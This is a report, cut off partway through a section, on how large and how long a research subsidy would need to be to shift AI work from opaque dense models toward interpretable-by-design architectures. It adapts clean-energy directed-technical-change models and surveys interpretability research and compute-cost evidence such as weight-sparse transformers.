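# How large a subsidy would it take to tip AI research toward interpretable architectures?

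## The choice between opaque and interpretable AI, and what a temporary subsidy is for

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. They can try to explain an ordinary model that is already trained, or they can train a different kind of model whose workings people can read. The AI assistants in wide use are ordinary models. Readable models are small, expensive for what they can do, and found mostly in research papers.

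A government or foundation that wanted to change this could pay researchers to work on interpretable models. It might have to pay indefinitely, or a few years might be enough if the models improved so much that researchers kept choosing them after the subsidy ended. Economists studying clean and dirty energy worked out when a temporary subsidy is enough, and their reasoning at least offers a way to frame the question for AI.

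### Dense models and why they are hard to read

A large language model takes a stretch of text and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It converts the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by its own set of weights, adds up the products and sends a result onward. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts billions of weights until the predictions are good, but they don't write the weights themselves. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that every neuron in an ordinary network connects to every neuron in the next layer. Such a network is dense, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero.

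A developer can print out every weight of a dense model, but the numbers do not correspond to concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal neuron that responds strongly to the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output toward blue things when someone raises its activation by hand. Researchers often find instead that a neuron responds to several concepts with no visible connection, a property known as polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, the idea that a dense network approximates a much larger and less tangled one, so several concepts have to share a neuron.

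Buyers have some incentive to pay for safety themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build on a supplier's AI and bear costs when it proves unsafe. The supplier can charge them more for a safer model, so it invests in safety without public money. But buyers have no reason to pay to prevent harm to third parties. The case for a subsidy rests on the value of preventing that harm, and on the assumption that interpretability helps to prevent it.

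### Explaining a finished model, and building a readable one

Post-hoc interpretability methods try to explain an ordinary model after training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, gives a small example. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and they found and could manipulate an internal step between the question and the answer that represented Texas.

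The researchers found that step by studying a partial imitation of the model, not its own neurons. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that they train a more readable component to imitate parts of the original model, substitute it for those parts, and trace the computation through this "replacement model". They then have to check separately that the original works the same way. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, regard reliance on such approximations as the basic weakness of post-hoc methods. They add that altering the original's own components in experiments gets closer to the truth but yields many small facts that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods of this sort explain a single token at a time, and finding a mechanism does not guarantee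 control over the behaviour. They consider these open problems, not fundamental barriers. A large practical attraction of post-hoc work is that nobody has to give up the model they already use.

A model is interpretable by design when its architecture or training forces part of its computation into a form people can read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the circuit, the smallest set of parts that performs the task. One task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it.

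The circuit for this works in two steps. In the first layer, a "quote detector" neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, while a "quote type classifier" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that moves information between places in the text) uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. To check it, the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the model still closed the quotation correctly. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed. Averaged over their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

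That explanation is much more complete than the one for the Texas step, but it covers a much simpler behaviour. The team worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took roughly one researcher-day. OpenAI concedes that large parts of these models remain uninterpreted, which is why the definition of interpretable by design refers to *part* of the computation.

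Forcing weights to zero is only one approach. Gao, Meng and colleagues sort the designs into five families:

- models built from functions that a person can plot or write down;
- models that route their predictions through named concepts;
- models that keep different factors of meaning in separate parts of their internal representation;
- models divided into modules, with a visible choice of which module handles which input;
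- models that training pushes toward few active connections or pathways.

They count a design as interpretable if its readable components lie on the "critical computation path", so that changing them directly changes the output. Some designs meet this test only partly. A model that must predict from a fixed list of concepts loses any information the list leaves out, so researchers often add a side channel to carry it. This improves performance but makes some of the computation opaque again.

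Funders need to know which architectures count as interpretable, and researchers disagree about which ones do. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many blocks. Gao, Meng and colleagues place them in the modular family, while Gao, Rajaram and colleagues class them as dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. The stricter classification, as dense, is safer for a funder. Knowing which block handled a token does not reveal what the block did with it, and a subsidy open to every mixture-of-experts model would pay for a good deal of ordinary AI development.

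The opaque line of research, which improves ordinary dense models, competes with the interpretable line, which improves models that are interpretable by design. Better post-hoc interpretability tools, however valuable, count here as part of the opaque line because they make dense models more tolerable and so weaken the reason to switch.

### Why researchers stay with the technology that is ahead

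Directed technical change is the economic theory of what makes researchers improve one technology rather than another. The idea goes back to the early twentieth century. According to Susskind's *Directed technological change* (2025), economists largely neglected it until they recently began applying it to problems such as climate change and the effect of AI on jobs.

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) sets out the climate version. In its model, an economy uses clean and dirty inputs, and in every period each scientist chooses which of the two to improve. Scientists earn more by improving machines that more people use. They also earn more by working on the more advanced technology, because each improvement adds more to a good machine than to a poor one. Prices have the opposite effect, because the less advanced technology supplies less and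 its output therefore sells for more. When users can easily switch between clean and dirty energy, this price effect is too weak to offset the other two. Since dirty energy starts ahead, all the research goes into it, clean energy does not improve, and the incentive to choose dirty energy is even stronger in the next period.

A subsidy can reverse this if it raises the profits from clean research enough to draw scientists over. From then on, clean technology improves while dirty technology stays where it was. Eventually clean technology is good enough to attract scientists on its own, and the government can stop paying. Delay makes the subsidy more expensive, because the gap between the technologies keeps growing and the subsidy must then last longer. This reasoning holds only if the two technologies are substitutes. If users need both together, research moves to whichever is behind even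 without a subsidy, and a temporary subsidy doesn't change where scientists end up in the long run.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) takes a historical example from earlier research on nuclear power. After the Second World War, engineers could build reactors cooled by heavy water or by ordinary "light" water. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were probably safer. But nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, and private companies followed that choice when they built civilian power stations, so the other designs fell behind.

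Something similar could happen in AI. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, describes how an architecture that becomes prevalent influences industry standards, teaching and research priorities, and biases practitioners toward it. This is expert judgement about energy-hungry models in general, and the report does not measure how researchers choose between opaque and interpretable designs.

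There is also an argument against helping the lagging technology. Gans studies two research paths whose harms nobody knows in advance. Spreading scientists across both makes it easier to switch if one turns out badly. But a regulator can also put more scientists on the leading path so that its benefits grow enough to outweigh the harm, and this can make diversification the wrong choice. He also finds that, in many settings, making developers liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. Whether this counts against a subsidy for interpretable AI depends on the kind of harm. Better dense models may well be worth a bounded harm. But extra benefits would do little to make up for an irreversible loss of control over AI systems, and liability would come too late.

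### Tipping, and what resembles it

Tipping is a change in the direction of research that outlasts the subsidy that caused it. The tipping threshold is how far interpretable architectures must have advanced relative to opaque ones for researchers to choose them without a subsidy. If the subsidy ends before that point, researchers may return to dense models and the gap may widen again, leaving some good papers but no lasting change in direction.

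Research has shifted when people choose to work on interpretable models without being paid extra, and deployment has shifted when hospitals, banks and software companies run those models in place of opaque ones. Acemoglu and colleagues show that deployment need not follow research. When clean and dirty inputs are substitutes but not close enough ones, a temporary subsidy can move every scientist to clean technology while dirty production keeps growing and still leads to environmental disaster. Better clean machines make the whole economy richer, and dirty inputs, now relatively scarce, sell at a higher price, so producers keep making them. Similarly, laboratories could do their new work on interpretable models while customers ran more opaque ones every year, which would disappoint an AI funder worried about the models in use. Partly for this reason, the energy economists recommend pairing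 the research subsidy with a tax on dirty inputs.

A field can also grow only for as long as the money lasts. Grants pay for posts and posts produce papers, so the count rises whether or not anyone would stay once the grants ended. Counts and shares can even move in opposite directions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, as research on attacking and constraining models expanded. The number of interpretability papers may nevertheless have more than doubled. The 2020 percentages match a total of only 34 papers, 19 of them on interpretability, while the smallest category of 2025, at 0.6%, implies a total above 150, which would put interpretability at 50 or more. Neither the count nor the share separates work on models that are interpretable by design from post-hoc work, or shows what researchers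 would do without their grants.

### What remains to be estimated

No published study appears to estimate how large a subsidy would tip AI research toward interpretable models. The closest work addresses related problems. Gans considers two competing paths, but for a generic technology. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research, which concerns how one laboratory divides its resources, not how architectures compete. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, study the direction of AI research using patent applications from 57 countries, but the policy they examine is privacy regulation.

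Two questions therefore remain open. One is how large a gap a temporary subsidy can close, given how far behind interpretable models start and how readily users would switch to them. The gap may be very wide, because Gao, Rajaram and colleagues themselves think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

The other question is whether interpretability research has the increasing returns that tipping requires, with each result making the next one easier or more valuable in that line specifically. For energy, Acemoglu and colleagues could reasonably assume that a better coal plant does little for solar panels. The two lines of AI research are less separate. The weight-sparse models use a standard transformer design and training algorithm, both borrowed from the opaque line, and their makers hope to use them to explain dense models. Such sharing makes it harder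 for either line to build a lasting lead.

A funder would first check under what conditions a temporary subsidy can work, then measure the starting gap and test whether the research builds on itself. The funder would use these results to set the subsidy's rate and duration, then a budget, and finally a rule for when to stop paying. There is no published estimate to start from, so the figures in this report are illustrations calculated from stated assumptions.

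## When a temporary research subsidy can be enough

Whether a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect on the direction of AI research depends on how readily users would switch between interpretable and opaque models, and on how much each line of research builds on its own past work. Acemoglu and colleagues modeled both factors for clean and dirty energy. An AI funder can use the same equations, replacing clean technology with interpretable models and dirty technology with opaque ones. The worked examples use parameter values from energy, so they are only illustrations.

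### How researchers choose a line

In the model, the economy makes one final product from two inputs. For AI these would be work done with interpretable models, in quantity Yᵢ, and work done with opaque models, in quantity Yₒ. Total output is

Y = [Yᵢ^((ε−1)/ε) + Yₒ^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily users switch between interpretable models and other models. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of interpretable models cuts their relative use by about 3%. The two kinds of model are substitutes when ε is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

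Producing either input takes labour and specialised machines, and α is the machines' share in production. For AI, the "machines" would be whatever embodies progress in one line, such as trained models and the software for training them. The average quality of a line's machines is its productivity, A. At the start of each period every scientist picks a line, starts work on one of its machines at random, and improves it with probability η, the research productivity. A success raises the machine's quality by a fraction γ and gives the scientist a monopoly on it for one period. If s is the share of all scientists who work in a line, then

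A this period = (1 + γηs) × A last period

The equation implies that the gap between the two lines closes only while the interpretable line grows faster. If research is equally productive in both, that requires more than half of all scientists. A subsidy can achieve this in the model because all scientists work on whichever line has the higher expected profit. If a real funder attracted a tenth of AI researchers, the gap would keep widening, but more slowly.

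Scientists compare the expected profits, Π, from research in the two lines:

Πᵢ/Πₒ = (ηᵢ/ηₒ) × (pᵢ/pₒ)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lᵢ/Lₒ) × (Aᵢ/Aₒ)

Here p is the price of each input, L is the labour employed in producing it, and the values of A are from the previous period. The ratio of research productivities is followed by the price effect, the market size effect and the direct productivity effect.

If α = 1/3, ε = 3 and interpretable machines are half as good as opaque ones, the direct productivity effect is 0.5. Interpretable work is scarcer and sells for about 1.6 times as much, which makes the price effect 2. These two effects cancel, as they would for any α and ε, apart from progress made within the period, so the opaque line's advantage comes from the larger market that has formed around it. Users buy much less of the more expensive input, so the interpretable line employs only 0.4 times as much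 labour as the opaque line, and research on it earns about 40% as much.

Solving for prices and labour gives a formula in terms of productivity alone:

Πᵢ/Πₒ = (ηᵢ/ηₒ) × [(1 + γηᵢsᵢ)/(1 + γηₒsₒ)]^(−φ−1) × (Aᵢ/Aₒ)^(−φ)

where φ = (1−α)(1−ε)

The term in square brackets accounts for progress during the current period and stays close to 1 if that progress is small. If the two lines are substitutes, φ is negative, so the exponent on Aᵢ/Aₒ is positive and the line that is ahead earns more. If they are complements, φ is positive and the line that is behind earns more.

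Lemma 1 of the 2012 paper turns this ratio into a rule about where scientists go. It is an equilibrium for all of them to work in the interpretable line if

ηᵢ × Aᵢ^(−φ) > ηₒ × (1 + γηᵢ)^(φ+1) × Aₒ^(−φ)

and for all of them to work in the opaque line if

ηᵢ × (1 + γηₒ)^(φ+1) × Aᵢ^(−φ) < ηₒ × Aₒ^(−φ)

Scientists divide between interpretable and opaque technology only when the two are equally profitable to work on. If the inputs are substitutes and interpretable technology starts far enough behind, every scientist works on opaque technology in every period unless someone intervenes.

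### How much of the gap the subsidy must close

A subsidy at rate q multiplies the profit from interpretable research by 1 + q. To bring every scientist over, the rate must satisfy

q > (ηₒ/ηᵢ) × (1 + γηₒ)^(−φ−1) × (Aₒ/Aᵢ)^(−φ) − 1

This form applies when ε is at least (2−α)/(1−α), which is 2.5 if α = 1/3. For a smaller ε, the middle factor becomes (1 + γηᵢ)^(φ+1), and a rate equal to the right-hand side is enough. Both versions raise the gap, Aₒ/Aᵢ, to the power −φ, which rises with ε. The more easily users can switch, the higher the subsidy has to be for a given gap, since more of the market has gone to the leader. Acemoglu and colleagues note that paying part of the cost of clean research, or taxing profits in the dirty sector, would give identical results.

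While the subsidy runs, Aᵢ/Aₒ grows by a factor of 1 + γηᵢ each period. The funder has to keep paying for D periods, where D is the smallest whole number that carries the ratio past the tipping threshold:

Aᵢ/Aₒ > (ηᵢ/ηₒ)^(1/φ) × (1 + γηₒ)^((φ+1)/φ)

(When ε is below (2−α)/(1−α), the last factor is (1 + γηᵢ)^(−(φ+1)/φ), and reaching the threshold exactly is enough.)

If research is equally productive in both lines, the first factor is 1 and the threshold is very close to parity. With 2% progress a period, the threshold is 1.005 at ε = 3 and 1.04 at ε = 1.5. The subsidy therefore has to close practically the whole gap. If it stopped when the interpretable line had reached 90% of the opaque line's productivity, with ε = 3, interpretable research would still earn only about 87% as much as opaque research, and every scientist in the model would go back to opaque technology.

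The point at which the subsidy can end depends heavily on how often research effort yields an improvement in each line. If a unit of effort yields an improvement half as often in the interpretable line as in the opaque one, the interpretable line must reach 1.7 times the opaque line's productivity before the subsidy can end at ε = 3, and about eight times at ε = 1.5. If it yields an improvement twice as often, 60% of the opaque line's productivity is enough at ε = 3. A funder therefore needs to know how fast each line improves for a given effort, as well as the productivity gap between them.

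Output also grows more slowly while the lagging technology catches up, because scientists are improving machines that fewer people use. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this loss by counting the periods of clean research needed to raise total output as much as one period of dirty research would. With ε = 3 and 2% progress a period, their formula gives between two and three periods for a twofold gap, and about 17 for a tenfold gap. The number also rises with ε, because when users can switch easily, most of them rely on the better technology and hardly benefit from improvements to the worse one until it overtakes. The easy switching that makes a temporary subsidy effective thus also increases the output lost during the transition.

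### Complements, weak substitutes and strong substitutes

When the two inputs are complements, the lagging line catches up without a subsidy. Scientists then divide their effort so that both lines grow at the same rate, and the interpretable line's share of scientists settles at ηₒ/(ηᵢ + ηₒ). A temporary subsidy doesn't change this long-run share.

Energy efficiency is a real example of this kind. *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* (Hémous and Olsen, 2021) describes work by Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, who estimated that the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is close to zero. Energy-saving technology began to advance rapidly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the three economists concluded that subsidies may not be necessary to direct research. In AI, an interpretable model that a company uses to check an opaque model's work would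 be a complement to the opaque model, because each extra opaque model in use produces more work to check.

Post-hoc interpretability resembles another case in Acemoglu and colleagues' 2012 paper, in which research either makes existing machines more productive or makes them pollute less. Subsidies for the less polluting machines can still prevent disaster, but the government has to pay them permanently because this research improves the old technology without replacing it. Tools that explain dense models improve on those models in much the same way. On this reasoning, a funder who wants more of these tools should expect to pay for as long as it wants the work done.

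The two technologies are weak substitutes if ε is between 1 and 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α = 1/3. Research can then tip while use of the opaque technology keeps growing without limit, in the long run by a factor of (1 + γηᵢ)^(α+φ) a period. With α = 1/3, ε = 1.25 and 2% progress, use grows about 0.3% a period, compared with 2% if research had stayed in the opaque line.

This growth stops if the inputs are strong substitutes, meaning ε is at least 1/(1−α). Above that value, use eventually falls, by about 2% a period at ε = 3. By Proposition 3 of the paper, a temporary research subsidy prevents environmental disaster if the inputs are strong substitutes and the environment starts in good enough condition, but it cannot do so if they are weak substitutes. In AI, the corresponding danger would accumulate with the use of opaque models, and tipping research could contain it only if ε is high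 enough and the funder starts early enough.

These boundaries depend on α. The value of one third comes from a model of a whole economy, but AI services may rely much more on machines and less on labour. If α were two thirds, strong substitution would require an ε of at least 3.

Even for energy, the value of ε is unsettled. Acemoglu and colleagues simulate their model with values of 3 and 10. Feng and Lazkano (2025), in *Energy Storage and Clean Energy Transitions*, list published estimates of 0.9 in an early study, 1.6 for the energy sector, 1.8 for electricity generation and 3 for industries outside energy. Most of these values make clean and dirty energy strong substitutes, though only just in electricity. At 0.9 they are complements, and a temporary subsidy would change nothing in the long run. There is some reason to expect a higher value for AI. A customer who sends text to a model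 and gets text back could switch to another model fairly easily if the two performed equally well. Buyers who have to justify decisions to a regulator may be less willing to switch, since an opaque model would not give them what they need, however low its price.

Feng and Lazkano add a subsidy for energy storage, which helps both wind farms and coal plants. A clean subsidy of q and a storage subsidy of z then multiply the relative return to clean research by (1 + q + z)/(1 + z), instead of 1 + q. If both rates are 100%, the advantage falls from a factor of 2 to 1.5. Grants for computing power or training software that both kinds of AI model use would dilute a targeted subsidy in the same way. Feng and Lazkano still recommend supporting storage when ε is low, and find that it shortens the time for which clean innovation needs a subsidy. They attribute this to storage helping clean energy replace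 dirty energy, but they don't test that explanation, because they hold ε fixed in each calculation.

### When each line can borrow from the other

The equation for A leaves no room for spillovers. Progress in the opaque line does nothing for the interpretable one, which amounts to full state dependence, or δ = 1. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, worked with a more general framework that allows partial state dependence. In Hémous and Olsen's version of it, the chance of success in the interpretable line is

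ηᵢ × (Aₒ/Aᵢ)^((1−δ)/2)

and the formula for the opaque line is its mirror image. At δ = 0, each line draws equally on what both have achieved. The lagging line then has a great deal to borrow and the leader has little. With a tenfold gap and δ = 0.5, a scientist in the lagging line is about 1.8 times as likely to succeed as she would be without spillovers, and one in the leading line about 0.6 times as likely.

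Research can tip only if a lead in one line still attracts more research after spillovers have helped the line that is behind. The test uses σ = 1 + (1−α)(ε−1), the elasticity of substitution between production workers (not the scientists) in the two lines. If these workers cannot switch lines, tipping requires δ > 1/σ. With α = 1/3 and ε = 3, σ is about 2.33, so δ must exceed about 0.43.

In the 2012 model, however, workers do move. Hémous and Olsen point out that the condition then becomes σ > 2 − δ, which is easier to meet because the leading line also gains workers and therefore a larger market. At ε = 3, it holds for every δ from 0 to 1. The table lists the value δ must exceed for several values of ε, with α = 1/3.

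| ε | σ | δ must exceed, if workers stay in their line | δ must exceed, if workers can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.43 | any value will do |
| 10 | 7.00 | 0.14 | any value will do |

In AI, the workers would be the engineers and other staff who build products on a model and run them. Most of them probably can't switch systems within a few months, but they can learn a new one over several years, so the last column is the better guide to a subsidy lasting many years. A funder who is unsure how freely people can move can still use 0.43 as a cautious standard at ε = 3. If ε is closer to 1.5, the two columns are close, and the research has to build on itself quite strongly either way.

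Spillovers make the subsidy cheaper at first. With a tenfold gap, ε = 3 and workers who can move, interpretable research earns about 5% as much as opaque research when δ = 1, and about 15% as much when δ = 0.5. But spillovers also make the interpretable line's own lead worth less later on, and some of the research the funder pays for improves the rival line. Hémous and Olsen report that Hart, who calibrated a climate model with these features in 2019, still found that the best policy included clean research subsidies, but in a smaller role, particularly because of spillovers. They describe a similar effect in a 2016 model that Acemoglu, Akcigit, Hanley and Kerr fitted to the US energy sector, where spillovers weaken path dependence without removing it.

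Acemoglu and colleagues' results still hold with partial spillovers, as long as clean technology, once far ahead, can advance on its own past results without needing dirty technology to keep up. Interpretable architectures that still relied on opaque ones for new training methods might not meet this condition, and their progress could stall soon after they took the lead.

### Evidence from the car industry

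Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested whether innovation depends on past innovation. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude minor inventions, they counted only those that the owner had patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. This left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005, held by 2,427 companies and 996 individuals.

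The study used fuel prices as a stand-in for a carbon tax. Each car maker sells in a different mix of countries, so a rise in American fuel tax matters more to a company that does much of its business there. The economists inferred each company's mix from where it had filed patents, and used it to calculate a fuel price for that company. They related each company's new patents to its fuel price the previous year, its own accumulated clean and dirty patents, and the patents of other firms in the countries where its inventors worked. They also allowed for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year.

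Companies that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Companies that had made more clean inventions in the past went on to make more of them, and the same was true of dirty inventions. A company was also more likely to innovate in clean technology if its inventors worked in countries where other firms were already doing so.

This is good evidence that researchers respond to profit and that past work steers later work. The effect of location suggests that much of past work's influence comes through the surrounding research community, so a funder might get more from building up a few places than from spreading grants thinly. But Aghion and colleagues did not observe research staying changed after a subsidy ended. They had to simulate future patenting to estimate what carbon tax would let clean technology overtake dirty technology. They also chose an industry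 in which patents protect inventors unusually well. AI researchers publish many of their methods, so a laboratory's own history may matter less.

The study's "grey" patents, which make combustion engines more fuel-efficient, have a close counterpart in AI in post-hoc interpretability tools. These patents reduce emissions per mile but also make dirty cars more attractive to buy, so their total effect on emissions is uncertain. Aghion and colleagues count them as dirty in their main results, just as this report counts post-hoc tools toward the opaque line. In their theory, a higher fuel price has no clear effect on grey research because it shrinks the market for dirty cars but makes fuel savings more valuable. Similarly, pressure on developers to explain their models could lead to better tools for dense models without changing the architecture.

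Research on electricity turned back toward fossil fuels after the American shale gas boom, which started in 2009 and made natural gas much cheaper. Hémous and Olsen describe a 2019 paper that found a sharp fall from then on in patents for renewable power relative to patents for fossil-fuel power. Renewable research had evidently not advanced far enough to hold its share against a cheaper rival. Research on interpretable AI could lose ground in the same way if opaque models became cheaper partway through a subsidy.

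Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2023) review more recent work in *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* and again find path dependence in firms' choice between green and dirty innovation. Aghion and David Hémous co-wrote this review, the car study, the shale gas paper and the 2012 model. The findings may well be right, but they are less independent of one another than findings from separate teams would be.

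### Switching costs, foresight and a rival that keeps moving

Scientists in the 2012 model can change fields instantly and without penalty. *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?* (Nowzohour, 2021) assumes instead that newcomers to clean research are less likely to succeed at first, with a penalty that grows with the square of the number who move at once. The policy that was best without this penalty gives scientists only just enough reason to move, so even a small penalty keeps them where they are, clean technology falls further behind, and the money achieves nothing. When the planner takes the penalty into account, the best policy is a higher subsidy and carbon tax, concentrated at the start, and the move takes about 15 years instead of five.

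Nowzohour does not model where the switching cost comes from, so the 15-year figure is not a forecast for any particular field. A more reliable lesson is that a funder should aim well above the calculated minimum, because a subsidy that is slightly too small can waste the whole budget, while one that is somewhat too large wastes only part of it. The switching cost may be fairly low in AI, at least for designs such as weight-sparse transformers that share their basic structure and training algorithm with dense models.

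Another dispute is over how far ahead scientists look. Patents in the model last one period, so scientists consider only immediate profit. Greaker and Heggedal objected in 2012, as Nowzohour recounts, that this exaggerates the need for a subsidy. An inventor who holds a permanent patent and expects carbon taxes to rise has a reason to work on clean technology now. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that even a permanent patent does not reward the inventor for later inventions that build on hers. Hémous and Olsen add that this missing reward hurts the lagging technology more. Much of the benefit of a better solar panel comes from the better panels that follow, while most of the benefit of a better coal plant is immediate. In 2018 Greaker and Heggedal, with Rosendahl, built a model in which new inventions displace old patents and each additional researcher in a field achieves less. In that model,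 clean research subsidies play a crucial role.

The objection is weaker in AI, where inventors have no equivalent of a rising carbon tax to expect. Far-sighted researchers who expect dense models to dominate would have more reason to stay with them. Foresight would help a funder only if researchers believed the funding would last until interpretable models caught up. Some might then move early to be well placed. A grant programme that comes up for renewal every year would be unlikely to persuade them that the funding would last that long.

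A technology may also improve as people produce with it, rather than through research. Nowzohour cites work by Mattauch, Creutzig and Edenhofer, who replaced directed research in the 2012 model with this learning by doing and found that the best policy then has to be permanent. If AI developers learn mostly from running their models for customers, supporting researchers will not be enough while customers stay with dense models. The funder would also have to support the use of interpretable models.

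Critics have also disputed the model's numbers. In a 2012 critique that Nowzohour summarises, Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne put in their own preferred parameters and found that the model's policy advice changed drastically. She notes that Acemoglu and colleagues discuss this sensitivity at length and prefer other values. That is a fair defence for energy, where economists have data to argue over, but for AI it leaves a wide range of possible answers. "Temporary" can also mean 200 years, which is how long the carbon tax in the original model lasts with the parameters Nowzohour uses.

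The assumption that fits AI least well is probably that the number of scientists is fixed. In the model, everyone who joins the interpretable line leaves the opaque one, which then stops improving until the other catches up. Hémous and Olsen warn that this assumption matters a good deal for the results. A real subsidy might instead bring in new people from mathematics or neuroscience, while work on the opaque line continued as before. The interpretable line would then narrow the gap only if it improved faster, which, with equal research productivity, would require more researchers than the whole opaque line has.

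A funder in one country also faces the problem that opaque research can continue abroad. Hémous and Olsen describe a model by Witajewski-Baltvilks and Fischer in which two countries trade machines, so inventors in each respond to demand in both. If the subsidising country is large enough, its research subsidy can also shift the other country's research toward clean technology. The United States or the European Union might have that much influence over AI, but a single foundation almost certainly would not unless it persuaded governments or large customers to join it.

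## Measure how far behind interpretable models start

The rate and length of a subsidy both depend on Aₒ/Aᵢ, the productivity gap between opaque and interpretable technology. Nobody can observe that gap directly, and the nearest measurable quantity is the cost ratio, k, which is the cost of getting a given capability from an interpretable model divided by the cost of getting it from an opaque one. Depending on the design, k could range from a little over 1 to about 1,000.

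The evidence is about compute, the amount of arithmetic a model needs, rather than money. Training a model takes compute once, and running it takes more each time. Researchers choosing what to work on care most about training compute, while users deciding whether to switch care most about the compute needed to run the model. To judge whether two models are equally capable, researchers usually compare their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

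### Weight-sparse transformers, the expensive end

In their discussion of limitations, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues roughly estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run.

Part of the extra compute comes from how they force weights to zero. Training starts with a dense model. After every step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually to the target, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can come back later because the procedure still computes an update for every weight. Training therefore takes as much arithmetic as a dense model of the same width, and nearly all of that arithmetic is for weights that end up as zeros.

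Hardware adds to the problem because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train models, are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else, which runs on slower circuits. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form solid blocks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that using the slower circuits and skipping the zeros is faster overall once fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but their current training method can't use software that does this.

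Even if it could, the saving in training would be limited. A training step involves three large matrix multiplications of about equal size. One produces the predictions and the other two work out the corrections. Skipping zeros speeds up two of the three, but not the one that calculates how each weight should change, because it multiplies two dense matrices. If the other two took no time, training would be only three times faster, and a penalty of 100 to 1,000 would still be about 33 to 330. The researchers think somebody may find a way to approximate the remaining multiplication, and they regard the engineering problems in general as tractable.

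They do not expect the penalty to disappear, however. Even a chip built for sparse models would need room for wiring to carry each weight to the right place, so it would fit less arithmetic into the same area than a chip built for dense blocks. They therefore doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable systems. They think it is more realistic to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which researchers could study for patterns that also occur in dense models.

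In return, a funder gets unusually good explanations. Each test task is a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Besides closing quotations, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, for example, or close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers train an on-off switch for each part of the network. The training turns off as many parts as possible while the model still performs the task to a fixed standard.

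The circuit for counting brackets marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Because this average shrinks as the text gets longer, the researchers predicted that the model would close a long enough nested list with too few brackets, and it did. The same method also made dense models of similar ability fail. Correctly predicting a failure nobody had seen is much stronger evidence of understanding than giving a plausible explanation of a success.

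The explanations are still narrow, because they cover what a circuit's parts do in one task but not everything those parts do elsewhere. The four main components of the circuit that closes quotations have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The bracket counter's six main channels have 283 connections, and the researchers think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

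The penalty also depends on how much readability the developer wants. At a given size, a model with more nonzero weights predicts better but is harder to read. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both prediction and readability, but the researchers struggled to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Nobody knows whether the range of 100 to 1,000 would hold for a model large enough to be useful.

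Sparse and dense models with equal losses seem to be good at similar things, so loss is probably a reasonable way to compare their capabilities. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues compared losses token by token and found that sparse models mostly had high losses on the same tokens as dense models. The losses matched about as closely as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points.

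In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe weight-sparse training as unstable and hard to scale, and they say it takes much more compute than ordinary training.

### Steerling-8B, the cheap end

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports a far smaller penalty for a different design. Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing tokens, whereas most language models are autoregressive and write one token after another. Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

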